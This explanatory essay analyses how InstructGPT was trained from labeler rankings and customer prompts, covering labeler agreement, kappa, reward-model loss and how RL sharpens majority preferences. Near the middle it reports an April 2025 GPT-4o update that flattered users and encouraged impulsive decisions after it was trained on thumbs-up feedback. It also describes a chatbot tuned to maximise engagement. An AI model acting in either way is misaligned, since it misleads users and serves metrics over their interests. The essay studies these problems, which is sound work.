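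Some rules had much less effect. The published instructions tell labelers to prefer outputs that correct a false premise, but when the researchers asked InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories and attributed one to "some experts". Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the training set contained too few prompts with false premises. If so, even a clear rule would have made little difference, because labelers could seldom apply it.

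### Who used the instructions later

Other developers used OpenAI's instructions as a model because they were detailed and public. The clearest case of direct reuse is *Comparison Labeling Instructions*, a short guide from June 2023 by machine learning researcher Nathan Lambert. Lambert (2023) describes it as partially derived from the InstructGPT guidelines. Labelers read two chatbot responses and rated which was more helpful on a scale from 1 to 8. The scale had no midpoint, so labelers who thought the responses were equally good still had to favor one slightly.

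Lambert's guide leaves out most of OpenAI's instructions, including the definitions of truthful and harmless and the trade-off rule. He defines "helpful" as whatever answer the labeler personally finds more useful, and tells labelers to think about which response they would prefer to get from the chatbot. This closely resembles OpenAI's principle for borderline cases, but doesn't mention a customer assistant. Lambert made OpenAI's last resort the main instruction, and labelers who followed it gave their own preferences far more directly than InstructGPT's labelers had.

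Lambert later wrote a book on the method, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which has the same title as the 2024 paper on culture and values. In the current text, as of 2026, he still cites the InstructGPT instructions as a popular example. He writes that an AI developer and the company supplying its labelers now agree on long documents covering details, special cases and priorities before work begins. Under a typical contract, the data then arrives in weekly batches over about six weeks, and the two sides use the first weeks to correct misunderstandings. The developer often discards a larger share of the early batches than of later ones because of quality problems.

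Labeling companies have also turned the kind of guidance OpenAI gave in its chat room into a more formal procedure. Mercor, which supplies AI developers with expert labelers, advises its clients in the undated *Writing great instructions* to update the instructions as labelers and researchers discover problems. It says projects most often record questions and answers in a shared spreadsheet. It warns against leaving such decisions in a chat channel, because people who join later will struggle to catch up. This was less of a problem for a team as small as InstructGPT's.

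It is hard to know how far OpenAI's wording has spread. Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines* ask for "helpful, accurate, and safe responses", which is very close to helpful, truthful and harmless, but these words are common, so the resemblance may be a coincidence. The rules that leading developers give their labelers are mostly private. Lambert found that, as of 2026, no developer of an open model had released all its human preference data along with the methods used to collect it. Developers have published more about the rules they give to models. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), for instance, consists mostly of instructions to the model.

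## The customers: how their prompts shaped the model without their judging it

Customers wrote most of the prompts that OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, but they did not judge the answers. Their share of the prompts rose with each training step, from 11 percent for demonstrations to 80 percent for rankings and 100 percent for reinforcement learning, calculated from the counts that Ouyang and colleagues give.

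If many customers ask for advertisements, the model will write a lot of them during training, but the labelers' rankings determine whether it learns to write loud or restrained ones. A customer could influence this only by stating a wish in the prompt; otherwise, a labeler had to guess it. About 26 percent of the reward model's training prompts contained an explicit constraint unrelated to safety, such as a maximum length, and labelers found that InstructGPT obeyed such constraints more often than GPT-3 did.

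### Who the customers were

OpenAI opened the API in June 2020 as a private beta. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* reported that only "qualified customers" would get access, and that companies including Reddit, the study app Quizlet and the chatbot maker Replika had tried it before the launch. OpenAI (2020) reported that it had received tens of thousands of applications by that September.

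For most of the InstructGPT project, OpenAI admitted customers to its API from a waitlist. It dropped the waitlist on 18 November 2021, ten months after the first instruct model went into beta and ten weeks before InstructGPT became the default. Even then, only developers in supported countries could sign up (OpenAI, 2021).

OpenAI employees were the "initial seeds" of the waitlist, which Ouyang and colleagues say biased the eventual group of customers toward the company's networks. It is hard to tell how strong this bias was, because OpenAI chose whom to admit and the researchers don't give the criteria, though most of the tens of thousands of applicants can't have been acquaintances of the staff. In any case, the customers were people who had heard of GPT-3 early, had a use for it and were willing to apply.

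The Playground's notice about training data appeared every time a customer switched to an instruct model, and OpenAI posted the same message in its Slack channel for developers. The researchers used customers' prompts only from the Playground because informed consent was easier to get there. That was a reasonable precaution, but it also excluded most of what end users typed. Customers consented only to the use of their prompts and had no say in which answer OpenAI would treat as the best.

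To keep the tasks varied, the researchers removed prompts that began with the same long stretch of text and took no more than about 200 from any one organization. Without the cap, a company testing hundreds of versions of one prompt could have dominated the data. Few customers came near the limit. The average customer contributed 5.35 prompts to the reward model's training data and 6.01 to the reinforcement learning data, which implies about 5,000 customers for each. An organization at the cap still contributed more than thirty times as many prompts as the average one.

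An automatic classifier marked about 96 percent of the instructions, including those the labelers wrote, as English. Ouyang and colleagues think the true figure may be 99 percent or higher because the classifier made mistakes. Their list of 36 other languages includes Esperanto and Tibetan but not Bengali or Tagalog, although Bangladeshis and Filipinos were the two largest groups in the labeler survey. InstructGPT's behavior reflected this mix. It could follow instructions in other languages, and it wrote a story in French about a time-traveling frog when asked in French, but it often answered in English.

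### What they asked for

Labelers sorted the customers' prompts in the reward model's data into ten kinds of task. The examples in the table paraphrase prompts that the researchers invented to resemble real ones.

| Use case | Share of prompts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 45.6% | Write a short story about a bear who befriends a seal |
| Open question answering | 12.4% | Say who built the Statue of Liberty |
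| Brainstorming | 11.2% | Suggest ten science fiction books to read next |
| Chat | 8.4% | Continue a conversation as a sarcastic chatbot |
| Rewriting | 6.6% | Make a very formal text more light-hearted |
| Summarization | 4.2% | Summarize a text for a second-grader |
| Classification | 3.5% | Rate how sarcastic a writer is being |
| Closed question answering | 2.6% | Give the moral of a short story supplied with the question |
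| Extraction | 1.9% | List the place names in a news article |
| Other | 3.5% | Look up "cowboy" on Google |

Researchers had previously trained models to follow instructions mainly on public datasets, which favor tasks with answers a computer can check. Classification and question answering make up about 18 percent of the customers' prompts, while generation and brainstorming make up about 57 percent. To see whether the difference mattered, Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on two large public collections, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. They compared the resulting models with OpenAI's own SFT model, which had learned from fewer than 13,000 prompts. On customers' prompts, labelers preferred the FLAN model's outputs to the SFT model's only 30 percent of the time, and the T0 model's only 27 percent of the time.

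This suggests that the choice of tasks matters a great deal, though the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. The public datasets came with their own answers, often very short, so the models also learned from different answers. The test used the kind of prompt OpenAI had trained its model to handle. And since labelers had written 89 percent of the SFT prompts, the result is stronger evidence about tasks that resemble what customers want than about the prompts customers wrote themselves.

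Few of the prompts raised moral questions directly. Besides the 7 percent or so with sensitive content, labelers marked 1.1 percent of the reward model's training prompts as asking for a moral judgment and 7.7 percent as asking for opinionated content. If these rates held for the prompts they didn't check, about 365 of the 33,207 asked for a moral judgment, which is about nine for each of forty labelers.

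The labelers' moral views probably hardly mattered for most of what customers did with the model. Someone who wants the place names in an article has little reason to care what the labelers thought about euthanasia. But the reward model was trained on only a few hundred examples of moral questions, most of them ranked by only one labeler each, so a single labeler's opinion could carry more weight there than in a task with thousands of examples.

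The labels also miss values that a prompt doesn't mention. One of the invented examples asks for a Facebook advertisement aimed at parents. The prompt doesn't ask for a moral judgment, but a labeler might have to rank an output that plays on parents' fears against one that lists the product's features, and so decide whether playing on those fears is acceptable.

OpenAI's rules limited the tasks customers could choose, which may help explain why sensitive prompts were rare. The company had always prohibited hate speech on the API. It published a longer list of banned content, including sexual material and political campaigning, when it announced the end of the waitlist. Most of the period in which the researchers could collect prompts had passed by then, but OpenAI had already been reviewing customers' products before they went live. When it released InstructGPT, OpenAI named "the preferences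 implicit in our API policies" among the influences on the model.

### Guessing what a stranger wanted

Ouyang and colleagues report that labelers, who had only the text of a prompt to go by, marked 7.9 percent of the reward model's training prompts as ambiguous. One of the researchers' invented examples reads only "start with where", and if these examples are realistic, some prompts must have been impossible to interpret.

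The 7.9 percent probably understates the difficulty, because a request can be clear and still have no best answer for everyone. The request for ten science fiction books is clear, but a good list for a twelve-year-old would be a poor one for someone who has read everything by Isaac Asimov, and the labeler doesn't know which of them is asking.

*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much such missing information affects people's judgments. The researchers took 3,580 queries from five datasets for testing language models and asked three models whether each query needed more context. All three agreed that 1,881 did, just over half. The researchers then had people compare pairs of answers to some of these queries. Some saw only the query, while others also saw a few facts about the asker, such as the high blood pressure of a person asking whether coffee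 is healthy.

With the added facts, people agreed with each other about 3 to 5 percentage points more often. That gain is modest, so missing context can explain only part of why people disagree about answers. Malaviya and colleagues also found that context made evaluators less likely to justify a choice by surface features such as style, and that it sometimes changed which of two models came out ahead. The experiment couldn't test whether anyone's choice matched what a real asker would have preferred, because language models had made up the facts about the askers.

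People who build search engines have long had the same problem. They need to label whether a web page is useful for a given search, and Thomas and Craswell (2023), in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, write that these labels ideally come from the person searching. Searchers' labels are hard to collect in large numbers, so companies usually pay outsiders, whose labels may be inaccurate. At Microsoft, Thomas and Craswell collected careful feedback from real searchers and used it to choose a language model and prompt whose labels agreed with that feedback.

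OpenAI could have run a similar check by asking a few hundred Playground customers to rank the outputs for their own prompts and comparing their rankings with the labelers'. Ouyang and colleagues report no such comparison. Without one, the labelers' agreement with one another and with the researchers can't show how well either group understood the customers.

### End users and everyone else

Even a labeler who guessed the customer's intention correctly might have favored an answer that the end user wouldn't want. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a customer that wants a model to maximize the time end users spend on its platform, which those users may not want.

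A year later, the chatbot company Chai Research pursued almost exactly this goal with a method based on InstructGPT's. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company trained a reward model for an app whose chatbots act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. The company took its labels from users' behavior instead of hiring labelers to rank responses. In the simplest version, a response counted as engaging if the user sent another message after it. The chatbot then drafted several responses to each message and sent the one that the reward model scored highest.

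In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70 percent longer, and the share of users who came back rose by more than 30 percent. Irvine and colleagues assume that people talk longer to a chatbot because they enjoy it. Many surely do, but a researcher can't tell from the length of a conversation whether the user is enjoying it, lonely, or following a habit they would like to break.

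Chai used a different model, and an API customer could have put such a goal into InstructGPT only through the wording of prompts, not by rating answers. One of the invented examples is Marv, a chatbot that answers questions reluctantly and sarcastically. When someone asks Marv how many pounds are in a kilogram, the customer who wrote the prompt wants a sarcastic reply, while the person asking may only want the number. A labeler who put helpfulness to the prompt's author first would have ranked the sarcastic answer higher. This does no harm, and most people who talk to Marv presumably know it's a joke. But the same deference to the prompt would also help a customer whose chatbot is supposed to talk people out of canceling a subscription. OpenAI later wrote rules for such conflicts, but InstructGPT's labelers had to settle them case by case.

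People who neither wrote prompts nor used a product had even less influence. A customer might ask the model to answer an email or turn a news article into rap lyrics, and the person who receives the email or appears in the article has an interest in the result. Ouyang and colleagues count this broader population among those with a stake in the model, but nobody represented it in the training. Labelers could protect such people by marking down cruel or misleading outputs, but the training data prioritized helpfulness to the user whenever it conflicted with an outsider's interests.

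The rule in the final evaluations about harm to an "end user" gave outsiders slightly more protection, because the instructions define end users as the people most affected by the task in the real world. That definition can include the person who receives the email, but the rule applied only when labelers tested the finished model.

### Prompts written for an earlier model

Customers wrote their prompts for the first instruct model, which had learned from the labelers' demonstrations, so the labelers' ideas about good answers affected what customers asked for next. Those requests then became the tasks on which labelers ranked outputs for the later models.

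People tend to ask a tool for what it does well. A customer who got a good story from the first model but a wrong answer to an arithmetic problem would probably have sent more requests for stories, and a customer who got nothing useful may have left. Generation might be the largest category partly because the early model was good at it. No published figures show how large this effect was. Measuring it would require data on how each customer's requests changed over time.

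The prompts customers sent to GPT-3 show that they adapted to the model they were using. A customer might tell InstructGPT to suggest names for a baby boy, while the GPT-3 version of that prompt is a list that begins with Alfred and Theo and stops at number three for the model to continue. Testing only on prompts written for instruct models would probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so Ouyang and colleagues repeated the comparison on prompts written for GPT-3. Labelers still clearly preferred InstructGPT, although its largest versions did slightly worse than before.

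InstructGPT's advantage therefore didn't depend on one style of prompt. The test is weaker evidence about the range of tasks, because both sets of prompts came from people OpenAI had admitted to the API. Neither set includes requests that users didn't make because the early model was bad at them, or requests that people without access would have made.

### When users judge the answers themselves

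OpenAI has since changed whose text it trains on. According to its developer documentation, it has not trained on data sent to the API since 1 March 2023 unless the customer agrees. But OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, states that ChatGPT is further trained on people's conversations unless they opt out.

Users can also supply some of the judgments. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) proposes training models on users' own conversations, including what they write when they are unhappy with an answer. The person who asked for the answer also judges it, so no stranger has to guess what the user wanted. Models trained this way did better than strong alternatives when measured on results for individual users, though the researchers used a fixed set of conversations rather than a live product.

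OpenAI's experience suggests that users' approval is an unreliable guide too. In an update to its GPT-4o model on 25 April 2025, the company added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI blames several changes that had each looked beneficial, and says the new reward probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. Some of its expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the users who had tried it liked it.

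## How often labelers agreed, and what 73 percent means

InstructGPT's labelers often disagreed about which answer was better. When two training labelers judged the same pair of outputs, they preferred the same one 72.6 percent of the time (±1.5 points). Held-out labelers agreed with each other 77.3 percent of the time (±1.3 points). Ouyang and colleagues call these rates quite high for such a complex task. When they later discuss whose preferences the model learned, they round the first rate to 73 percent and write that labelers "disagree with each other on many examples".

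At 73 percent agreement, two labelers who each rank the same four outputs will, on average, order one or two of the six pairs differently. If they rank nine outputs, they will differ on about ten of the thirty-six pairs. These disagreements mostly don't appear in the training data, because the researchers usually collected only one labeler's judgment of each comparison.

The held-out labelers agreed more often than the training labelers, which is odd because they hadn't passed the screening test. The gap of 4.7 points is well outside the margins of error, which are 95 percent confidence intervals. But those margins may be too narrow, because pairs from one ranking aren't independent. A labeler who dislikes one long output will mark it down against all the others. If the researchers calculated the margins in the simplest way, the training labelers' rate comes from about 3,400 pairs. At thirty-six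 pairs per ranking, those could come from fewer than a hundred prompts.

Ouyang and colleagues don't explain the gap. The two groups may simply have judged different material. Held-out labelers judged outputs only in evaluations of the finished models, where some outputs came from GPT-3, which often failed to attempt the task. Training labelers also ranked outputs for the training data, where most outputs came from SFT models and presumably resembled each other more. This difference could have a large effect on agreement. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, agreement ranged from about 65 percent for the weakest labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85 percent for the best labelers on the easiest. Screening may also have selected people who noticed problems others missed, or the held-out group may have happened to be like-minded. To find out, the researchers would have had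 to compare the groups' agreement on the same outputs.

### Correcting for chance

Two people who choose between two outputs by tossing a coin will agree half the time, so 73 percent is less impressive than it sounds. Cohen's kappa is a standard statistic that corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. For the training labelers, it is (0.726 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or about 0.45, and for the held-out labelers it is about 0.55.

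This calculation assumes that labelers picked a winner in every pair, but the labeling website encouraged them to give outputs of similar quality the same rank. The researchers don't say how they counted these ties in the agreement rates.

Kappa depends somewhat on how the researchers counted ties. Suppose labelers rate one pair in five as a tie. If the researchers left out every pair that either labeler had tied, chance agreement is still 50 percent and kappa is still 0.45. If they treated a tie as a third answer, which the other labeler had to match, chance agreement falls to 36 percent and kappa rises to 0.57. If they counted a tie by one labeler and a preference by the other as half an agreement, chance agreement is 52 percent and kappa is 0.43.

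OpenAI's other projects suggest that 0.45 is about right. In the 2020 summarization project, the researchers excluded comparisons in which either person was indifferent. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) used the half-agreement method in *WebGPT*, a project that trained GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web. Several people worked on both projects and on InstructGPT, so they probably used one of these methods again for InstructGPT.

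### Agreement in other projects

Kappa also makes it possible to compare InstructGPT with OpenAI's 2019 project, in which labelers picked the best of four outputs and would have agreed only 25 percent of the time by guessing. For summaries of Reddit posts, Ziegler and colleagues found that two labelers agreed 46 percent of the time and two of the researchers 61 percent. A labeler and a researcher agreed just 38 percent of the time. (The paper's main text gives some of these figures to the wrong pairs of people. The ones here come from its appendix, which describes how the researchers estimated them.)

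Labelers in 2019 therefore seem to have agreed with each other about summaries more than they agreed with the researchers. The margins of error are wide, at 2 and 5 points, but the pattern fits the researchers' suspicion that some labelers were rewarding copied sentences. Sharing that habit, which nobody had asked for, could have made labelers agree with each other more often. In the project's other measured task, choosing the happiest continuation of a story, labelers agreed slightly more with the researchers than with each other.

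By 2020, when OpenAI supervised its labelers closely, they agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. That gap is too small to show that labelers understood the researchers' standard better than the researchers did. The margins of 2 and 4 points are one standard error in that paper, so 95 percent intervals would be about twice as wide. Both rates also come from summaries written by a single model. Across all the training data, labelers agreed with researchers about 73 percent of the time and with each other 72 percent of the time.

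The rates for WebGPT were almost the same, at 74 percent between researchers and labelers and 73 percent between labelers. This is a bit surprising, because the work was much slower. Labelers spent about ten minutes on each comparison and checked whether references supported the claims in each answer. If haste had been the main reason for disagreement in the other projects, the WebGPT labelers would probably have agreed more. But paragraph-length answers to open-ended questions may have been harder to judge, which would have offset the extra care.

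Anthropic's figure of about 63 percent isn't directly comparable with InstructGPT's 73 percent. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports it as the rate at which Anthropic's researchers agreed with the company's crowdworkers, so the closest OpenAI figures are the 77 and 74 percent between researchers and labelers. Anthropic's researchers measured the rate on about 320 examples, which they suspected were unrepresentative because their preference model (Anthropic's term for a reward model) also scored several points lower on them than on the full test set.

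Some of the difference between the companies is probably real. Anthropic gave its workers less guidance than OpenAI did, so their judgments were less likely to match the researchers'. Anthropic also kept only comparisons in which the worker expressed more than the weakest available preference. That should have removed many close calls and raised agreement, yet the rate was still low.

| Project | People compared | Agreement | Chance | Kappa |
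|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Two labelers | 46% | 25% | 0.28 |
| | Researcher and labeler | 38% | 25% | 0.17 |
| | Two researchers | 61% | 25% | 0.48 |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Two labelers | 72% | 50% | 0.44 |
| | Researcher and labeler | 77% | 50% | 0.54 |
| | Two researchers | 73% | 50% | 0.46 |
| Nakano and colleagues | Two labelers | 73% | about 50% | 0.46 |
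| | Researcher and labeler | 74% | about 50% | 0.48 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Two training labelers | 72.6% | about 50% | 0.45 |
| | Two held-out labelers | 77.3% | about 50% | 0.55 |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Researcher and crowdworker | 63% | 50% | 0.26 |

In all three OpenAI projects from 2020 to 2022, agreement between two labelers had a kappa of about 0.45. Agreement between two researchers was hardly higher in 2019 or 2020, even though the researchers had designed the tasks. Some of the disagreement therefore seems to come from the comparisons themselves rather than from anything specific to contract labelers.

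### Slips or real differences

Labelers may disagree because one of them made a mistake or because they want different things from an answer. The reason affects whose preferences we can say InstructGPT learned. If labelers share the same preferences and sometimes make mistakes, a large number of rankings will still show what those preferences are, but if their preferences differ, there is no single set to find.

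Suppose first that every disagreement is a slip. Each pair has one better output, and each labeler picks it with the same probability p, independently of the others. Two labelers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)². For this to equal 0.72, the rate in the 2020 summarization project, p must be about 0.83. Each labeler would then give the shared answer about five times in six. (InstructGPT's 72.6 percent gives almost the same result, 0.84.)

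Under this assumption, the majority of three such labelers picks the better output with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or about 92 percent. A researcher who is also right 83 percent of the time should match that majority about 78 percent of the time, either because both are right (0.92 × 0.83) or because both are wrong (0.08 × 0.17). In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the majority of three labelers matched the researchers 77 percent of the time, close to this prediction, while a single labeler matched them 72 percent of the time.

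Real differences in preference can produce the same agreement rates as noise. Suppose that labelers never make mistakes, and that for every pair of outputs 83 percent of people prefer one and 17 percent prefer the other. Two people picked at random will agree 72 percent of the time, and the majority of three will match a fourth person 78 percent of the time. The rates would be the same if everyone had the same preferences but each person chose the wrong output at random 17 percent of the time.

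Most labelers must have leaned the same way on many of the pairs they disagreed about, because a majority vote of three labelers predicted a researcher's choice better than one labeler did. If labelers had been unanimous on 44 percent of pairs and evenly split on the other 56 percent, two labelers would still have agreed 72 percent of the time. But voting would not have helped, because on the evenly split pairs the majority would have been as random as a single vote. This evidence concerns summaries, mostly of Reddit posts about relationships, and Ouyang and colleagues report no similar test for InstructGPT.

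Discussion resolved many of the researchers' own disagreements. In the summarization project, they agreed about 95 percent of the time on comparisons they had talked over, and 65 to 80 percent of the time on the rest. Presumably one of them had often missed an error or misread the post, and changed their mind when the other pointed it out. But people also give in to colleagues without being persuaded, and these were a few researchers at one company with a common goal. Strangers discussing whether a chatbot should take a side on abortion would probably agree less often.

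Many disagreements arise because honest people weigh the same flaws differently, rather than from slips or differences in moral values. Ziegler and colleagues point out that labelers often had to choose among summaries that each had some flaw. One might leave out an important point while another repeats itself. The researchers found it hard to be consistent themselves. They suggested asking labelers to describe what was wrong with a summary instead of choosing the best one, because people who disagree about which flaw is worst may still agree that each flaw is real. Malaviya and colleagues found that missing information about the person asking also plays a small part.

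An overall agreement rate can also hide sharp disagreement on rare subjects. If labelers had split evenly on every prompt that asked for a moral judgment (1.1 percent of the total) and agreed at the usual rate on everything else, the overall rate would have fallen by only about a quarter of a point, far less than its margin of error. An even split on every prompt that asked for opinionated content (7.7 percent) would have lowered it by less than two points. The 73 percent mostly reflects how labelers judged stories, lists and factual answers. Ouyang and colleagues don't break it down by type of prompt.

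### Asking the same person twice

Researchers can separate slips from lasting differences by having labelers judge some of the same pairs again. If InstructGPT's labelers shared the same preferences and differed only through random slips, each would have contradicted their own earlier choices about 27 percent of the time, as often as they contradicted a colleague. If they differed only in their preferences, they would almost never have contradicted themselves. Ouyang and colleagues report agreement only between different people, so we don't know where between these extremes their labelers fell.

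Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, propose using this kind of repetition to check the quality of labelers' work. In their model, a labeler pays attention to a certain share of comparisons and guesses on the rest. Someone who guesses on a fifth of the comparisons, but always repeats a careful choice, will match their own earlier answers 90 percent of the time. Unlike comparing labelers with an expert, this check doesn't penalize a careful labeler for having unusual preferences.

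The usual alternative is to compare a labeler's choices with an expert's, much as OpenAI compared labelers with its researchers. To see how well this could work, Liu and colleagues estimated what share of people would prefer each answer in four preference datasets. In three of them, most pairs were close calls, so even under ideal conditions an expert would need to check roughly 100 to 500 of a labeler's comparisons to tell reliably whether the labeler was guessing on some of them. The fourth had mostly clear-cut pairs and required far fewer checks. Nakano and colleagues had each WebGPT labeler complete about 100 comparisons that the researchers had also judged, which is enough to notice someone who guesses most of the time but perhaps not someone who guesses occasionally.

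Liu and colleagues' argument is persuasive but mainly mathematical. They compared the two methods by assuming various rates at which careful people change their minds, rather than measuring how often real labelers do so. Their model also leaves out a weakness of repeating questions, which is that labelers can be consistent without judging carefully. A labeler who always picks the longer answer without reading either one will be perfectly consistent, as would the labelers of 2019 who may have checked only for copied sentences. Labelers who remember their first choice may also repeat it to avoid looking careless. A high rate of self-agreement would show that labelers' choices were stable, but the researchers would still have to find out whether those choices reflected values, tastes or shortcuts.

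### Tests on labelers the model hadn't learned from

A model trained on forty people's preferences might please only those forty people. To test for this, Ouyang and colleagues asked held-out labelers, who had produced none of the training data, to judge the finished models' outputs. At every model size, these labelers preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's about as often as the training labelers did.

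That is reassuring, but the comparison was easy to win, because people with very different values can agree that an answer is better than no answer. A harder test would have compared two versions of InstructGPT trained on different groups' rankings, because those versions would differ mainly where the groups' preferences did. The researchers call the experiment preliminary and say more work is needed on broader groups of users and on inputs where people disagree about what the model should do.

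They also ran a more sensitive test with the reward model. They split the training labelers into five groups that had each supplied about the same amount of comparison data, trained a reward model on the rankings of four groups, and measured how well it predicted the choices of the fifth. They did this for each group in turn, with three random starting points. The reward models predicted the choices of labelers they had learned from 72.4 percent of the time, and those of the unseen group 69.6 percent of the time. (The paper's appendix swaps the two labels, which would mean that the models did better on strangers. The main text's version is almost certainly the right one.)

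The drop of 2.8 points is small but larger than the margins of error, 0.4 and 0.9 points. The reward models evidently learned something specific to the labelers whose rankings trained them. Most of what they learned also applied to other labelers, which would be impossible if each labeler had ranked purely by personal taste.

A reward model predicted a familiar labeler's choice about as well as another labeler would have, at 72.4 against 72.6 percent. If all the disagreement came from random slips, a perfect reward model would have matched individual labelers about 84 percent of the time by always picking the shared answer. The actual models fell well short of that, either because they hadn't fully learned what the labelers had in common or because the labelers had less in common than the slip explanation assumes.

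A small drop doesn't mean that the labelers had similar values, either. The reward model isn't given the labeler's identity when it scores an output, so it can only learn what is typical of the people in its training data. With about forty labelers in five groups, each model was trained on roughly thirty-two people and tested on the remaining eight or so. If every group had the same mixture of opinions, a reward model would do nearly as well on the unseen group as on the others, however strongly the people within each group disagreed. The test could detect a difference between the groups' averages, but it would almost entirely miss a minority spread evenly among them.

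All the labelers in both tests came from the same vendors, did the work for pay and judged the same kind of prompts on the same website. The five groups had also passed the same screening test and took guidance from the same researchers. If the instructions led everyone to favor cautious answers, a reward model would predict that preference in every group and so generalize well across them. These tests therefore can't distinguish preferences that most people share from preferences the labelers acquired on the job.

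WebGPT's researchers worried that their detailed criteria might not match what real users wanted, so for one evaluation they hired new contractors who had never seen those criteria and gave them only brief instructions. These contractors preferred the model's answers to the highest-voted answers on Reddit 69 percent of the time. The usual labelers, following the detailed instructions, had compared the model's answers with those written by people using the same browsing tool, and preferred the model's 56 percent of the time. The two results don't show how much the instructions mattered, because the competing answers also changed, and both groups would have had to judge the same pairs of answers to measure that.

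## How the rankings of many labelers became one score

InstructGPT's labelers disagreed about roughly one in four pairs of outputs, but the language model learned from a single score for each output. Ouyang and colleagues trained one reward model, with 6 billion parameters, on all the labelers' rankings together and used its scores to train InstructGPT models of every size. A reward model with 175 billion parameters might have predicted labelers' choices slightly better, but it was less stable in training and reinforcement learning with it would have required much more compute.

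### From rankings to scores

The researchers trained the reward model on pairs of outputs from each ranking. Each ranking produced six to thirty-six pairs, but the researchers dropped ties, so the training data didn't show when a labeler had found two outputs equally good. Each remaining comparison included the prompt, the output the labeler preferred and the one they liked less, but not the labeler's identity.

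The researchers then adjusted the reward model to make the following quantity, called the loss, as small as possible:

loss(θ) = −(1 / C(K, 2)) × E_D[ log σ( r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l) ) ]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | The reward model's parameters, which training adjusts |
| x | A prompt |
| y_w and y_l | The output the labeler preferred (the winner) and the other one (the loser) |
| r_θ(x, y) | The reward model's score for output y as an answer to prompt x |
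| σ | The logistic function, σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t), which turns a gap between two scores into a probability |
| log | The natural logarithm |
| E_D | The average over D, the set of all comparisons |
| K and C(K, 2) | The number of outputs in a ranking, and the number of pairs they form |

When two outputs have the same score, the reward model gives a 50 percent chance that a labeler prefers the first. That chance rises to 70 percent if the first output scores 0.85 higher, and to 95 percent if it scores 3 higher. The higher the probability the model gives to the labeler's actual choice, the smaller the loss. The loss depends only on the gaps between scores, so adding ten points to every score would leave it unchanged. The researchers therefore shifted the scores so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged zero.

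Dividing by the number of pairs makes a ranking of nine outputs count as much as a ranking of four, rather than six times as much. The researchers also processed all the pairs from one ranking together. When they had shuffled the pairs from all rankings, the reward model fitted its training data too closely and predicted new choices less accurately.

Suppose ten labelers compare answers A and B, and seven prefer A. The average loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the gap between the answers' scores is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, because the predicted probability that a labeler prefers A then matches the actual 70 percent. With no gap, the average is 0.69. With a gap of 3, it is 0.95, because the loss is only 0.05 for each labeler who chose A but 3.05 for each who chose B. The gap therefore reflects how the labelers split, but, like an agreement rate, it doesn't show whether mistakes or real differences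 in preference caused the split.

Only one labeler judged most of the comparisons in InstructGPT's training data, so the data would usually contain a single vote between A and B rather than a split. The reward model could predict roughly 70:30 only by generalizing from other labelers' choices between similar answers to other prompts. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that having several labelers judge each example could have shown where they disagree, and so where a single model is unlikely to suit all of them.

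### What happens to a 70:30 split

A reward model that preserves a split doesn't guarantee a language model that does. Reinforcement learning raises the average score of the model's answers, minus a penalty for drifting from the SFT model. Ouyang and colleagues set the strength of this penalty, β, to 0.02. If training went on until no further improvement was possible, the probability of each answer would be proportional to

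(the SFT model's probability of that answer) × e^(score / β)

as Xiao, Li and colleagues explain in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024). Dividing the gap of 0.85 by 0.02 gives about 42, so the optimal model's odds of answering A rather than B are the SFT model's odds multiplied by e to the power 42. That is more than a billion billion. Even if the SFT model had given answer B a million times as often as A, the optimal model would almost never give it.

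*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes the same effect as raising people's preferences to the power 1/β, which is 50 for InstructGPT. The table applies this formula to two answers that the SFT model gives equally often.

| Labelers who prefer A | Answers that are A, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 88% |
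| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.9999% |
| 70% | 70% | 99.98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

The calculation describes an optimum that InstructGPT didn't reach. It also applies only to the version that Ouyang and colleagues trained without GPT-3's original training text, because the default version's objective had an additional term that rewarded the model for predicting that text. Both versions were trained on each prompt only about eight times, far too few to learn odds of a billion billion to one. Xiao and colleagues infer from public information that OpenAI also limited the effect by stopping training early. They note that this reduces the distortion without removing it, because training still moves toward the same optimum. Ouyang and colleagues don't report how often InstructGPT gave answers that only a minority of labelers would have preferred.

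Whether this sharpening is harmful depends on why the labelers disagreed. If the 30 percent who chose B had misread the prompt, a model that nearly always answers A corrects their mistakes, much as a majority vote would. Slocum and colleagues accept this point. But if the 30 percent understood the prompt and preferred B, users who share their preference will hardly ever get that answer.

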